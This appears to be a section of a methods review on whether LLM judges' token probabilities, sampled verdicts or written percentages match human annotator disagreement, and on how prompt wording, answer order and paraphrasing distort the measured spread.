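The experiments described so far used different items, models and measures for each route, so their scores don't show which route comes closest to human raters. A fair comparison gives one judge the same items and changes only the route. Few studies do this for all three routes. Lee and colleagues compared only token probabilities and sampling in 2023, and Ni and colleagues compared only written distributions and sampling in 2026. The prompt also often changes with the route, and its wording can matter more than the route.

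### Token probabilities against sampled answers

Lee and colleagues tested nine instruction-following models on ChaosNLI. To get token probabilities, they numbered the options in the prompt and read the probability of each number. For sampling, they drew up to 500 answers per item, using one prompt with numbered options and another that asked the model to name its choice (for example "neutral"). The table gives the Jensen-Shannon distance from the human votes (lower is better) for five of the models, averaged over 100 random items from each of the three ChaosNLI sets.

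| Model | Token probabilities, numbered options | Sampling, numbered options | Sampling, named options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XXL | 0.258 | 0.263 | 0.232 |
| OPT-IML-Max 30B | 0.273 | 0.280 | 0.233 |
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) | 0.282 | 0.279 | 0.315 |
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) | 0.330 | 0.334 | 0.344 |
| Stable Vicuna | 0.328 | 0.504 | 0.502 |

Most of the apparent difference between routes comes from the wording of the prompts, which the middle column separates from the route. When both routes used numbered options, their distances from the raters differed by at most 0.018 for eight of the nine models, as expected for single-token answers. Switching from numbers to names moved the OPT model 0.047 closer to the raters and text-davinci-002 0.036 further away. Lee and colleagues conclude instead that the better route depends on the model, and they went on to use sampling for the Flan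 and OPT models and token probabilities for GPT-3 and Stable Vicuna.

Stable Vicuna is the exception, with a gap of 0.176 on the same prompt. A low sampling temperature or replies that didn't begin with an option number could cause this. In *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions* (2024), Pavlovic and Poesio point out that Lee and colleagues don't report the temperature, so the cause is unclear.

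Lee and colleagues also tested the models on the 100 items with the highest human entropy. For text-davinci-003, the distance rose from 0.325, its average over the three full sets, to 0.435, and for Flan-T5-XXL it rose from 0.233 to 0.300. But Stable Vicuna's distance fell from 0.334 to 0.189, the best score of any model on these items, and the small Flan-T5-L's fell from 0.289 to 0.256, so their statement that the match worsened for every model is wrong by their own figures.

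They call Stable Vicuna's result a coincidence. A more likely explanation is that distance measures give better scores to models that spread their probability across the labels. Stable Vicuna was uncertain about most items, and on one of the textual-inference sets it picked the majority label 34% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. By contrast, text-davinci-003 had an entropy below 0.1 on most items, so it scored worst on the items that divided people.

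Neither pattern suggests that the models' spread followed human disagreement. Lee and colleagues grouped 318 items by why people disagreed, such as differing views of what is probable, and found no relationship between model and human entropy in any of the groups. RoBERTa-Large, a 355-million-parameter model fine-tuned on textual inference, came closer to the human votes than any of the nine language models on two of the three sets.

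### All three routes on offensive text

Pavlovic and Poesio ran all three routes on GPT-3.5 Turbo, using 101 items from each of three English datasets. Raters had labelled posts about Brexit for hate speech, conversations with chatbots for abuse, and posts on mixed topics for offensiveness. For sampling, Pavlovic and Poesio asked the judge for its own yes-or-no verdict ten times at each of three temperatures and counted the answers. They also averaged the token probabilities over ten calls, because the values varied slightly between calls. The table gives half the Manhattan distance between each route's output and the raters' labels.

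| Route | Brexit posts | Chatbot conversations | Mixed topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written distribution | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Sampling, temperature 2 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Sampling, temperature 0.8 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Sampling, temperature near 0 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Token probabilities, any temperature | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.24 |

The written distribution did worst by a wide margin on all three datasets. The token probabilities barely changed with temperature, probably because the service calculates them before applying the temperature setting.

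Pavlovic and Poesio attribute sampling's advantage mainly to items on which all the raters agreed. If every rater calls a post harmless, ten harmless verdicts have a distance of 0, while a written forecast of 30% "hateful" has a distance of 0.30. Unanimous items make up 69% of the full Brexit dataset, 86% of the chatbot conversations and 42% of the mixed posts. The advantage did not come from a spread that resembled the raters' disagreement, because ten runs at a temperature near 0 are nearly identical, yet their distances are close to those at temperature 2.

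A judge that always returned the raters' majority label, with no spread, could have done about as well as the best routes. Its distance on each item would equal the share of raters in the minority. Given the levels of agreement above and the number of raters, its average distance would be between 0.05 and 0.16 on the Brexit posts, at most 0.07 on the chatbot conversations, and between 0.12 and 0.23 on the mixed posts. The scores in the table are therefore compatible with a judge that predicts majority labels well but provides no information about disagreement.

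Sampling results improved steadily with temperature only on the mixed posts, the most disputed of the three datasets. Even there, sampling did not clearly match the size of the human spread better than the written distributions did. The average gap between human and judge entropy was 0.27 for the written distributions, against 0.31, 0.30 and 0.24 for sampling at temperatures near 0, 0.8 and 2.

### Survey opinions

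Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) reached the opposite conclusion about written distributions in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*. They asked five models how groups such as Democrats, women or the people of a particular country would answer survey questions. Two of their three datasets cover political and cultural attitudes. For the third, 346 people rated how likely they were to read some of 235 books, with about 38 ratings per book.

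A model could write the percentages, list 30 simulated answers in one reply, or answer with a single letter while the researchers recorded the token probabilities. They did not run the models repeatedly, but the token probabilities for a one-letter answer show what many runs at temperature 1 would produce. The table gives the total variation distance from the real answers.

| Model | Written percentages | List of 30 answers | Token probabilities | Token probabilities, temperature adjusted |
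|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 | 0.273 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 | 0.469 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 | 0.296 |

The unadjusted token probabilities did worse than giving every option the same probability, which scored 0.363. They were heavily concentrated on one or two options, which hurts the score more here than on offensive posts because survey respondents are seldom unanimous. This difference in items may explain much of the conflict with Pavlovic and Poesio. GPT-3.5 Turbo appears in both studies, and its written distributions lost on items where most raters agreed but won on questions that divide people.

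Adjusting the temperature nearly closed the gap for GPT-3.5 Turbo (0.296 against 0.291). Its token probabilities contained about as much information about the respondents' answers as its written percentages did, but at the wrong level of confidence. The adjustment also halved GPT-4's distance. It hardly helped Llama, which is odd. A high enough temperature makes any set of probabilities nearly uniform, and that would have reduced Llama's distance to about 0.363. Probably either the temperature was not chosen to minimize this distance or some options were missing from the recorded probabilities.

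Meister and colleagues call the difference between the first two columns a knowledge-to-simulation gap. It ranges from 9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 44% for Claude Opus. Part of the gap is noise, since even 30 random draws from the true distribution would differ from that distribution by 0.115 on average. If the models' lists contain that much noise and it combines with the other errors as the root of the summed squares, it accounts for nearly all of GPT-3.5 Turbo's gap but less than a third of Claude Opus's.

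The wording may again be a confound, because a request for a group's answer, like the World Values Survey prompt in the previous section, may invite the most common one. However, Meister and colleagues found the same concentration when they told a model the bias of a coin and asked it to simulate a flip, which has no typical answer. The percentages and lists the model wrote followed the stated bias much more closely.

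Meister and colleagues also had people guess the distributions for the American survey questions and the books. The human guesses were off by 0.250 on average, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4's written percentages. They consider this a weak benchmark, because people are known to misjudge the views of the opposing party, and nobody would replace a survey with such guesses.

### Written percentages against majority votes

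Ni and colleagues ran the largest comparison between written distributions and repeated sampling. They used HelpSteer2, the Gab Hate Corpus and the three yes-or-no emotion questions from GoEmotions. They tested judges of four sizes, from 8 to 70 billion parameters, with three kinds of reasoning and with and without worked examples in the prompt. Across the five datasets, this gives 120 pairs of settings that differ only in the route.

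In one arm, Ni and colleagues asked the judge for the percentage of annotators who would choose the positive label. In the other, they ran it ten times, at temperature 0.6 for reasoning models and 0.7 for the rest, and used the share of positive verdicts as the estimate. They measured performance on 1,000 random items per dataset and on the disputed subsets, where the minority share was between a third and a half.

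| Measure | Settings in which the written percentage won |
|---|---|
| Variance correlation, random items | 95.0% |
| Distance, random items | 92.5% |
| Distance, disputed items | 98.3% |
| F1 on the majority label, random items | 28.3% |

Ni and colleagues recommend asking for percentages to estimate disagreement, and warn that sampling can miss it. Their results are consistent across models and datasets, but because of what the sampling prompt asked, they don't justify such a general conclusion about sampling.

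The prompt asked the judge to predict how the majority of human annotators would label the item. For the toxic reply, which 60 of 100 raters called toxic, the correct answer is "toxic" in every run. A perfect judge would therefore show no spread on this reply or on any other item with a clear majority. On the disputed items, its distance would be between 0.33 and 0.50 because it answered the question correctly. The arm that asked for percentages could reach a distance of 0.

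A real judge model's answers to the majority question do vary between runs, because the model is sometimes uncertain which side has the majority. The sampled verdicts therefore partly reflect human disagreement, but they distort it. Suppose a judge's estimate of the share of human raters who call an item toxic is right on average but varies between runs with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the judge answers "toxic" whenever the estimate is above 50%.

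| Human share for "toxic" | Human variance | Runs with the verdict "toxic" | Variance of the verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 84% | 0.13 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 98% | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 99.9% | 0.001 |

The judge's sampled verdicts are almost unanimous even when only 70 of 100 human raters agree. A more accurate judge, with a smaller standard deviation, would vary even less, so in this arm a judge that is better at the task gives a worse estimate of human disagreement. Sampling predicted the majority label best because the judge was asked for that label each time, and ten answers predict it better than one.

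Ni and colleagues show that asking a judge for the split among raters works better than repeatedly asking it for the majority label and counting the answers. They don't test the shortcut of giving a judge the raters' own question and treating its runs as raters. A fairer prompt would ask which label one annotator, picked at random from the pool, gave to the item. If 60% of annotators chose "toxic", a perfect judge would then return "toxic" in 60% of runs at temperature 1, and both methods would have the same target.

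A fairer test would also need more than ten runs per item. With only ten runs on an evenly split item, even a judge whose answer probabilities exactly matched the human split would give an estimate of that split that was off by 0.12 on average.

The written percentage would probably still do better. In the previous section, single draws were far worse than written percentages even when the prompt stated the target distribution, and the biased coin result supports the same conclusion. But we can infer little about the size of the advantage from the written percentage doing better in 98.3% of settings, because one arm was asked a question with a single right answer.

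### Reasoning models and disputed items

Ni and colleagues also compared two ways of training a judge. Developers train conventional chat models on human preferences between answers. They train reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 partly through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses problems whose answers can be checked automatically, such as those in mathematics and programming. Ni and colleagues paired each reasoning model with a conventional model built on the same base. The comparison used only written percentages and added models with 671 billion parameters, for a total of 50 settings.

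On the disputed items, the reasoning models won only 18% of the settings. Forcing them to reason for longer, by replacing the marker that ends the reasoning with the word "Wait", brought little reliable improvement. Conventional models did benefit from chain-of-thought prompting, which tells the model to write out its reasoning before answering. This prompting won between 64% and 72% of the settings, depending on the measure.

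To find out why, Ni and colleagues read the output for 40 items on which DeepSeek-R1 and its conventional counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, gave different forecasts. In 85% of cases, the reasoning model focused on the annotation guideline and assumed everyone would apply it the same way, while the conventional model considered raters with different backgrounds. Ni and colleagues suggest that training on problems with one right answer makes a model focus on the objective parts of a prompt.

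The averages complicate this account. The table combines the five datasets. It uses Ni and colleagues' scores for prompts without worked examples, averaged over model sizes. The last two rows show results for small text classifiers that they fine-tuned on human labels.

| Judge | Variance correlation | Distance, random items | Distance, disputed items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, no reasoning | 0.224 | 0.254 | 0.260 |
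| Conventional, chain of thought | 0.235 | 0.235 | 0.211 |
| Reasoning model | 0.240 | 0.228 | 0.246 |
| ModernBERT, fine-tuned | 0.288 | 0.195 | 0.156 |
| DeBERTa-V3, fine-tuned | 0.346 | 0.184 | 0.175 |

Of the three prompted judges, the reasoning models were closest to the raters on random items. They had the better result on this measure in 62% of the settings, a difference Ni and colleagues mark as statistically significant. On disputed items, they fell between the two conventional prompts, but with worked examples in the prompt they were the furthest from the raters, at 0.264 against 0.243 and 0.238. There was no significant difference in variance correlation.

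More extreme forecasts would produce this pattern. If all the raters call a post hateful, a forecast of 95% is closer than one of 75%, but if they split 60 to 40, 75% is closer. A judge that assumes everyone follows the guideline the same way would give extreme forecasts. It would score better on items raters agree on, which make up most of a random sample, and worse on disputed ones, even if it ranked items by disagreement just as well. The evidence therefore suggests that reasoning models' forecasts show too little disagreement, but not that the models are worse at identifying which items divide people. Comparing the average variance of the forecasts with that of the raters would help settle this.

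### Worked examples and model size

Adding five examples with their human percentages to the prompt made the forecasts worse overall. On disputed items, prompts with examples did better than prompts without them in only 37% of 75 settings. The effect varied between datasets. On random items, examples reduced the distance in 80% of the settings for hate speech but in none for chatbot preferences.

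Meister and colleagues found that examples helped people and every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo. Their examples showed how the same group had answered the five survey questions most similar to the one at hand. A Republican's view of one gun law is a good predictor of their view of the next, but an even split among raters on one pair of chatbot answers is little help in predicting the split on another pair. The two results are therefore compatible, and they suggest that an example helps if it contains information about the same people's views on a similar matter.

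Larger models generally did better, but more consistently on the majority label than on disagreement. Performance rose with size in 87% of 30 settings when measured by the majority label, and in 57% when measured by distance on disputed items. For negative emotion, larger models had lower variance correlations in all six combinations of reasoning and examples.

### How good the best scores are

A win rate can show that one judge is better than another even when both are poor. On the disputed items, a judge that always answered 50% would have a distance of at most 0.17, because the minority share is never below a third. Ni and colleagues report averages over model sizes for the prompted judges, and these are all at least 0.19, on every dataset and with or without examples. Even with the best model size for each combination of dataset, reasoning and examples, only 4 of 30 scores are below 0.17.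 The comparison favors the constant judge unfairly because it includes only disputed items, but a judge that could recognize disputed items would have the same information.

The classifiers are a more practical standard. They have a few hundred million parameters and were trained on at most 2,000 items per corpus, each with at least four raters. Ni and colleagues compare them with the best prompted judge for each dataset. The highest variance correlations were as follows.

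| Dataset | Best prompted judge | Best classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot preferences | 0.230 | 0.020 |
| Hate speech | 0.461 | 0.554 |
| Positive emotion | 0.274 | 0.336 |
| Negative emotion | 0.444 | 0.530 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.183 | 0.289 |

The classifiers did better on four of the five datasets, even though the prompted judges' figures come from the best of many settings, selected using the human labels. Based on the squared correlations, the best prompted judge accounts for about a fifth of the variation in human variance on hate speech and negative emotion, and for 3% to 8% on the other three datasets. With so few raters per item, even a perfect judge would have a correlation well below 1.

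On chatbot preferences, the classifiers learned almost nothing about disagreement. Yet their distance on the disputed preferences was 0.09 to 0.11, smaller than the best prompted judge's 0.18. A classifier that can't tell the items apart does best by predicting close to the overall average, which is near 50% for preferences between two answers. The smaller distance is therefore probably another case of hedging, though Ni and colleagues count it as a success for training on human labels.

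### Newer models

*Beyond Hard Labels* (Wang and Li, 2026) reports scores for more recent judges, but only for written probabilities. GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B read news sentences and social media comments. Five experts had each labelled the news sentences as factual, mixed or the writer's opinion, and raters had labelled the comments as hate speech, not hate speech or unclear. The prompt asked how probable each category was, not what share of raters would choose it. Wang and Li compared the written probabilities with a version that assigns all the probability to the model's most probable category. The table gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence of each from the human votes.

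| Model | News, written probabilities | News, top category only | Hate speech, written probabilities | Hate speech, top category only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.157 | 0.294 | 0.268 | 0.293 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.130 | 0.259 | 0.178 | 0.232 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.162 | 0.303 | 0.280 | 0.332 |

The "top category only" columns show what sampling would give if a judge repeated the same verdict in every run, as some recent models nearly do. The written probabilities were closer to the raters than the top category alone in all six cases. The gap was about half as large on news and 9% to 23% smaller on hate speech. Most of the hate-speech comments had only two or three votes, so the human shares there are rough.

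Hedging alone could reduce the divergence, but Wang and Li also have evidence that the probabilities are informative. When a model labelled a news sentence "factual", the experts agreed more often if the model had given that label a higher probability. The same was true of "writer's opinion" but not of "mixed", the category where it would be most useful to know how people divide.

*Label and Explanation Variation in LLM-Based Annotation* (Kulmizev, Lombart and colleagues, 2026) uses textual inference, the same task as Lee and colleagues. Wang and Li report that the models' labels in this study partly reproduced the pattern of human disagreement, and that results differed between models.

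Neither Ni and colleagues nor Wang and Li ran all three routes on the same items. Among these studies, only Pavlovic and Poesio's test of GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for judge verdicts. It used 303 items, mostly with two to six raters each. A stronger test would use a current model and items with around 100 raters each. It would ask the model for a random rater's label in the sampling and token-probability routes, and for the percentage of raters who chose each label in the third.

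## How wording and answer order change the measured spread

Rerunning a judge on one prompt doesn't capture the variation that comes from the prompt itself. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that repeated runs measure decoding noise, while anyone who uses a judge has to choose one phrasing, which affects the verdicts. An analyst can include that effect by rewording the question, swapping the order of the answers or changing the scale. The pooled verdicts then usually vary more. Whether the extra spread is related to human disagreement depends on where it comes from, so different prompts can't be assumed to represent different raters.

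### Splitting the spread by prompt version

Suppose an analyst asks whether a reply is toxic in several wordings and runs the judge many times on each. Write qᵥ for the share of "toxic" verdicts under version v. The law of total variance splits the variance of the pooled verdicts into the average variance within a version and the variance of the shares between versions:

Var(y) = Eᵥ[qᵥ(1 − qᵥ)] + Varᵥ(qᵥ)

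If three wordings give shares of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the average variance within a wording is 0.18 and the variance between wordings is 0.06. The total is 0.24, which equals the variance among the 100 people who split 60 to 40 on the toxic reply. A judge with a share of 0.6 under every wording has the same total, all of it within wordings. With two options, the total depends only on the average share, so it can't be used to tell an undecided judge from one whose answer depends on the wording.

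The equation has the same form as the one that splits human ratings into inconsistency within raters and disagreement between them, with prompt versions in place of raters. But it holds for any set of prompts, including one with typos, so it isn't evidence that the versions vary the way people do.

With ten runs per version and a true share of 0.8, chance alone adds 0.016 to the apparent variance between versions. Subtracting the mean of q̂ᵥ(1 − q̂ᵥ)/(n − 1) across versions removes this excess on average. If the versions' shares follow a normal distribution, the standard error of the variance estimate is as large as the variance itself with three versions, and about a third as large with twenty.

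The split also assumes that every version asks the same question. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) formally requires the versions to share the same task or rubric, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and way of scoring. *JudgeSense* (2026) notes that if this condition fails, a judge that answers both versions correctly looks unstable. For example, "Is this reply toxic?" and "Would this reply offend some readers?" can have different correct answers.

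### A position effect in two worked examples

Swapping two answers is the cleanest change to a prompt, because no word changes its meaning. Let p be the judge's probability of preferring answer X to answer Y. The log-odds of p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.9 has odds of 9 and log-odds of about 2.2. A simple model of the position effect adds a shift b for whichever answer comes first:

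log(p / (1 − p)) = s + b if X comes first, and s − b if Y comes first

Here s is the preference based on content alone. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) use this model in *DIAL*, with a separate b for each of 21 judges, whose verdicts they collected in both answer orders. The table applies the model to two pairs of answers with b = 2.2. The evenly matched pair has s = 0, and the pair with a clear favorite has s = 2.2, which would give X a share of 0.9 on content alone.

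| Pair | Share for X when first | Share for X when second | Average variance within an order | Variance between orders | Pooled variance | Variance from content alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Clear favorite | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.09 |

An analyst who always shows X first sees a variance of 0.09 on the evenly matched pair and concludes that X is the clear winner. Always showing Y first gives the same variance, but Y appears to win. The analyst can see that the pair is tied only by pooling the verdicts from both orders.

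On the pair with a clear favorite, pooling creates the opposite error and overstates disagreement. The pooled share for X is 0.74, so an analyst who treats the verdicts as raters would report that about 26 people in 100 prefer Y, when the figure based on content alone is 10. The extra variance comes from the judge's bias toward the first answer, which produces an even split in one of the two orders.

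Pooling the two orders corrects the average preference in one sense, because the two shifts cancel for an evenly matched pair and the answer with the better content always gets the larger share. But it also pulls every other share towards 50%. For nearly even pairs, *OSCAR* (2026) derives the exact factor by which pooling multiplies the log-odds, 1 − D², where D is the difference between the two orders in the share for an evenly matched pair. With b = 2.2, D is 0.8 and the factor is 0.36, so a content preference of 60% shows up as 54%. A judge with a strong position effect therefore appears almost insensitive to quality. When a fitted model left out position, the judge's estimated sensitivity to quality fell from 1 to 0.08 as the position effect rose from 0 to 4, but it stayed at 1 when the model included position.

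Averaging the log-odds instead of the verdicts avoids the problem and gives the variance that the content alone would produce. For the clear favorite, the log-odds of 4.4 and 0 average to 2.2, which converts to a probability of 0.9 and a variance of 0.09. For the evenly matched pair, 2.2 and −2.2 average to 0, which converts to a probability of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25.

Reporting the two parts of the variance separately is a weaker safeguard. It shows that almost a third of the 0.19 comes from answer order, but the variance within an order, 0.13, is still above the 0.09 that comes from content. On the evenly matched pair, the variance within an order is only 0.09, so an analyst can't just discard the variance between orders and keep the rest.

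Averaging log-odds is difficult with sampled verdicts because the runs may all agree, and a share of 1 has infinite log-odds. When the true share is 0.99, ten runs all return X about 89% of the time. The analyst then needs token probabilities, a small correction such as adding half a verdict to each count, or a model fitted to many pairs at once. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) explains that such a model can identify a constant position effect because the order varies within a pair. On a simulated judge without any bias, however, the method recovered a smaller share of the best items with the bias terms (0.79) than without them (0.86).

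All of this assumes that the shift is additive in log-odds and that swapping the answers only reverses its sign. The size of the shift can vary between pairs without biasing the average for any one pair. But a judge could instead pick the first answer regardless of content in 30% of runs and otherwise prefer X with probability 0.9. Its share of verdicts for X would then be 0.93 when X comes first and 0.63 when X comes second. Averaging the log-odds gives 0.83 and pooling the verdicts gives 0.78. Both are below 0.9, so both methods overstate the spread. Two shares per pair aren't enough to tell which model is right. Checking requires comparing how well each model predicts new verdicts across many pairs.

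A shift of 2.2 is large but realistic. *BayesJudge* (2026) estimates position effects of about −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5 when they compare summaries. All three favour the second answer. If these estimates are read as log-odds shifts like b, the shift in the worked example is slightly smaller in size than Claude Haiku 4.5's. The raw counts also show a strong bias in that model. Among the pairs on which it chose the same position in both orders, it chose the second answer 794 times and the first answer once.

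Having a judge write out its reasoning doesn't reliably make its verdicts less sensitive to answer order. Wang and colleagues measured the gap between a judge's verdicts in the two answer orders. Leaving out the reasoning always reduced the mean squared gap, even when it increased the mean absolute gap, so the change mainly removed extreme reversals.

### The Coin Flip Judge

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare two good answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question at temperature 1. On average, 13% to 14% of a judge's runs went against its majority verdict. The rate varied widely by question. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict every time on 8 questions and split 54% to 46% on two others.

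GPT-4o-mini's majority verdict was answer A on 21 of the 29 questions (72%), which Yagubyan reports as a significant preference for the first position. GPT-4.1-mini chose A on 17, which chance could easily explain. The GPT-4o-mini result is weak evidence of a position effect because A may not mean the first position. Yagubyan states that the order was random across runs, but also that GPT-4o-mini wrote every answer A and GPT-4o wrote every answer B. If A refers to GPT-4o-mini's answer regardless of position, the judge may have preferred answers from its own model, a possibility Yagubyan acknowledges.

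Yagubyan also counts 24 of the 29 questions as individually showing position bias. For GPT-4o-mini, these are the 24 questions on which at least 72% of the runs agreed, so a judge that consistently recognized the better answer would also be counted as biased. *BayesJudge*, which compared verdicts on the same pair in both orders, found that this model tended to favor the opposite position from the one Yagubyan reports.

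To test the effect of wording, Yagubyan gave both judges ten of the questions with a second template and ran each template 20 times. The majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question (25%). Yagubyan calls the templates semantically equivalent, but the second also tells the judge to think step by step, so the 25% mixes the effect of wording with the effect of reasoning.

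Some of these changes would occur even with the same template. If a judge splits 54 to 46, two sets of 20 runs on the same prompt have opposite majorities about 31% of the time. But chance probably doesn't explain all five cases, because Yagubyan's resampling suggests that 20 runs give a different majority from the full 50 on only about 3% of questions.

Eleven runs were enough, on average, to recover the majority verdict of 50 runs with 95% probability. On the 15 least stable questions, even 50 runs were not enough. Agreement with the 50-run majority only means that the judge's verdict under that prompt has settled. More runs would not show what another template would have produced, or remove a preference for one position if the answer order stayed fixed. Even with 50 runs each, the two judges had the same majority verdict on only 22 of the 29 questions. No people labelled the answers, so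 the study can't show which judge or template was closer to human opinion.

Larger studies confirm that prompt changes matter, but they do not establish a typical effect size. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests judges on software agents' use of tools, changing the temperature moved Qwen3-32B's agreement with the reference labels by at most 0.6 percentage points. Replacing a structured rubric with a one-sentence instruction lowered agreement by 4.8 to 6.5 points. When a different judge rated a different model's output, the effect of replacing the rubric changed in size and, on hard queries, in direction.

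*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) also finds that the effect of a prompting strategy varies by judge. The choice of judge accounted for 8.7% of the variance in scores and the prompting strategy for 1.2%, but their interaction accounted for another 5.6%. A strategy that makes one judge stricter may therefore make another more lenient, so an analyst can't measure the effect of wording on one judge and subtract it from another's verdicts.

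Choosing a supposedly neutral style of prompt doesn't help much either. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) classified 50 prompts by features such as role description, sentence structure, layout and length. Grouping the prompts by any of these features predicted how well models agreed with one another no better than grouping them at random.

### Paraphrases and personas as simulated raters

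Some analysts vary the text being judged instead of the instructions, or write it in the voices of different people, and treat the resulting variation in answers as a range of opinion. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) includes the controls needed to see what this variation consists of. In that study, a judge had to decide whether each of a set of consumer complaints about US financial companies deserved no action, a non-monetary remedy or money.

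Two models rewrote every complaint in 36 styles, with instructions to preserve every fact. The styles combined two age groups, three types of place, two levels of education and three levels of social status. The main results come from the 72,000 rewrites of 1,000 complaints that Priest had kept aside.

The detailed measurements come from Jev 1.13.0, a TypeSafe system that returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of generating text. Each scoring therefore gives a full distribution over the three remedies. Priest also tested GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, but these returned a single label. The table shows the average total variation distance between two of Jev's distributions for the same complaint.

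| What differs between the two scorings | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.021 |
| The options appear in reverse order | 0.058 |
| Paraphrase by the other model, same persona | 0.091 |
| Paraphrase by the other model, different persona | 0.092 |

Reversing the answer options shifted the distribution nearly three times as far as scoring the same text again. A paraphrase shifted it further, but changing the persona as well made almost no difference. The 36 personas therefore differ from one another little more than two paraphrases in the same persona do.

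Priest also split the variance within each complaint in the probability that Jev gave to a monetary remedy. Systematic differences between the two rewriting models accounted for 47%. Another 39% was mostly the wording of individual paraphrases, though it could include persona effects that only one of the rewriting models produced. Option order and scoring noise made up 12%. Persona effects that appeared in both models' rewrites accounted for about 1.6%. Nearly all of that was specific to individual complaints, and only 0.04% came from a persona being treated more or less generously across complaints.

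Priest designed this split after seeing the main results, so the exact shares deserve less weight than the planned comparisons. Only two models did the rewriting, so the 47% in particular could be quite different with another pair. But the distances in the table suggest the same conclusion.

An analyst who uses such paraphrases as simulated raters would therefore get a spread that depends heavily on which model wrote the paraphrases. As with repeated runs, none of the simulated raters would be consistently strict or lenient.

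The 1.6% figure does not apply directly to personas that describe the rater, such as those Kamath and colleagues tested, because Priest's personas changed how the complainant wrote. The same control would work for rater personas. If two wordings of one persona produce verdicts as far apart as two different personas do, the personas add nothing beyond the effect of paraphrasing.

Two models checked a sample of the paraphrases and found material changes to the facts in 3.3% and 11.7% of them, though they seldom flagged the same ones. Removing the flagged texts left most of the instability in place. GPT-4o-mini still made different decisions about money for two versions of the same complaint at 94% of the original rate.

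Priest's study shows how much variation rewording can produce when the facts stay nearly the same. Priest collected no human labels, so the study can't show whether Jev's distribution moved more on complaints that people would disagree about.

### Score scales and several ratings in one run

The answer format also affects the spread. Yagubyan's judges scored each answer separately from 1 to 10, as well as comparing answers directly. GPT-4o-mini's average scores for the two answers to a question differed by only 0.19 points, while its scores for one answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 from run to run. If independent scores like these decided the comparisons, the lower-rated answer would win about 41% of the time. When GPT-4o-mini compared the answers directly, the median share of runs against the majority was 4%, so its judgments appear much more consistent in that format.

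Yagubyan interprets this as forced choice exaggerating small differences in quality. Alternatively, a judge that sees both answers together may detect differences too small to show up on a ten-point scale, where both answers usually got a 9 or a 10. Either way, the judge's spread in one format doesn't estimate human disagreement in the other.

Rounding alone can make the measured spread differ between items. Suppose a judge's underlying rating of every reply varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the judge reports the nearest whole number. A reply with an average underlying rating of 7.0 gets a 7 in about 90% of runs, and its reported scores have a variance of 0.10. A reply with an average of 7.5 gets 7 and 8 equally often, and its reported scores have a variance of 0.25. The judge is equally uncertain about both replies, but the second seems far more contested because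 its average lies on the boundary between two scores.

Asking the judge to rate several attributes in one run adds another kind of dependence. A judge that has just scored a reply low for correctness has that score in its context when it rates helpfulness. Researchers who study human raters call this carry-over a halo effect, and Sunkavalli includes it among the rating errors that the essay-scoring audit examined.

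Carry-over from earlier ratings to later ones matters most for a total or average score. If five attributes each have a variance of 1 and vary independently, their average has a variance of 0.20. If each pair has a correlation of 0.8, the variance of the average is 0.84. A wide spread in the overall score can therefore come from one early rating that differs between runs and shifts the later ones. Rating each attribute in a separate run removes this effect, though human raters who fill in all five on one form may also show a halo effect.

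Ranking many answers in one reply can also introduce position effects. Wang and colleagues compared methods for ranking lists and found that asking directly for the ranking produced the largest position effect, while a method with intermediate steps produced the smallest.

### Sensitivity as a sign of ambiguity

Variation between prompt versions can also be seen as useful information rather than a nuisance, because a judge whose verdict changes with the wording is probably looking at an ambiguous item. The position model partly supports this view. With a shift of 2.2, the variance between orders is 0.16 for an evenly matched pair, 0.06 for a content share of 0.9, and only 0.002 for a content share of 0.99. Reversals should therefore occur mostly on pairs that the judge finds close. Similarly, Yagubyan found that the second template made verdicts less consistent mainly on questions that were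 already borderline under the first.

But an item that is a close call for the judge may not be a close call for people. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, tested this against human labels. They took yes-or-no classification tasks from 14 political science studies, and all three labelled the same 100 texts from each study without discussing difficult cases. Then 13 models labelled those texts under the same instructions. For most of the models, small prompt changes altered the label significantly more often on texts the three researchers had disagreed about. Repeated runs of one model could also signal ambiguity, but how well they did so varied.

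This is the best evidence for the opposing view, and it supports using sensitivity to choose texts for human review. But it doesn't show that sensitivity measures how much people disagree. Three coders choosing between two labels can only be unanimous or split two to one, so the test can't distinguish a population that divides 80 to 20 from one that divides evenly.

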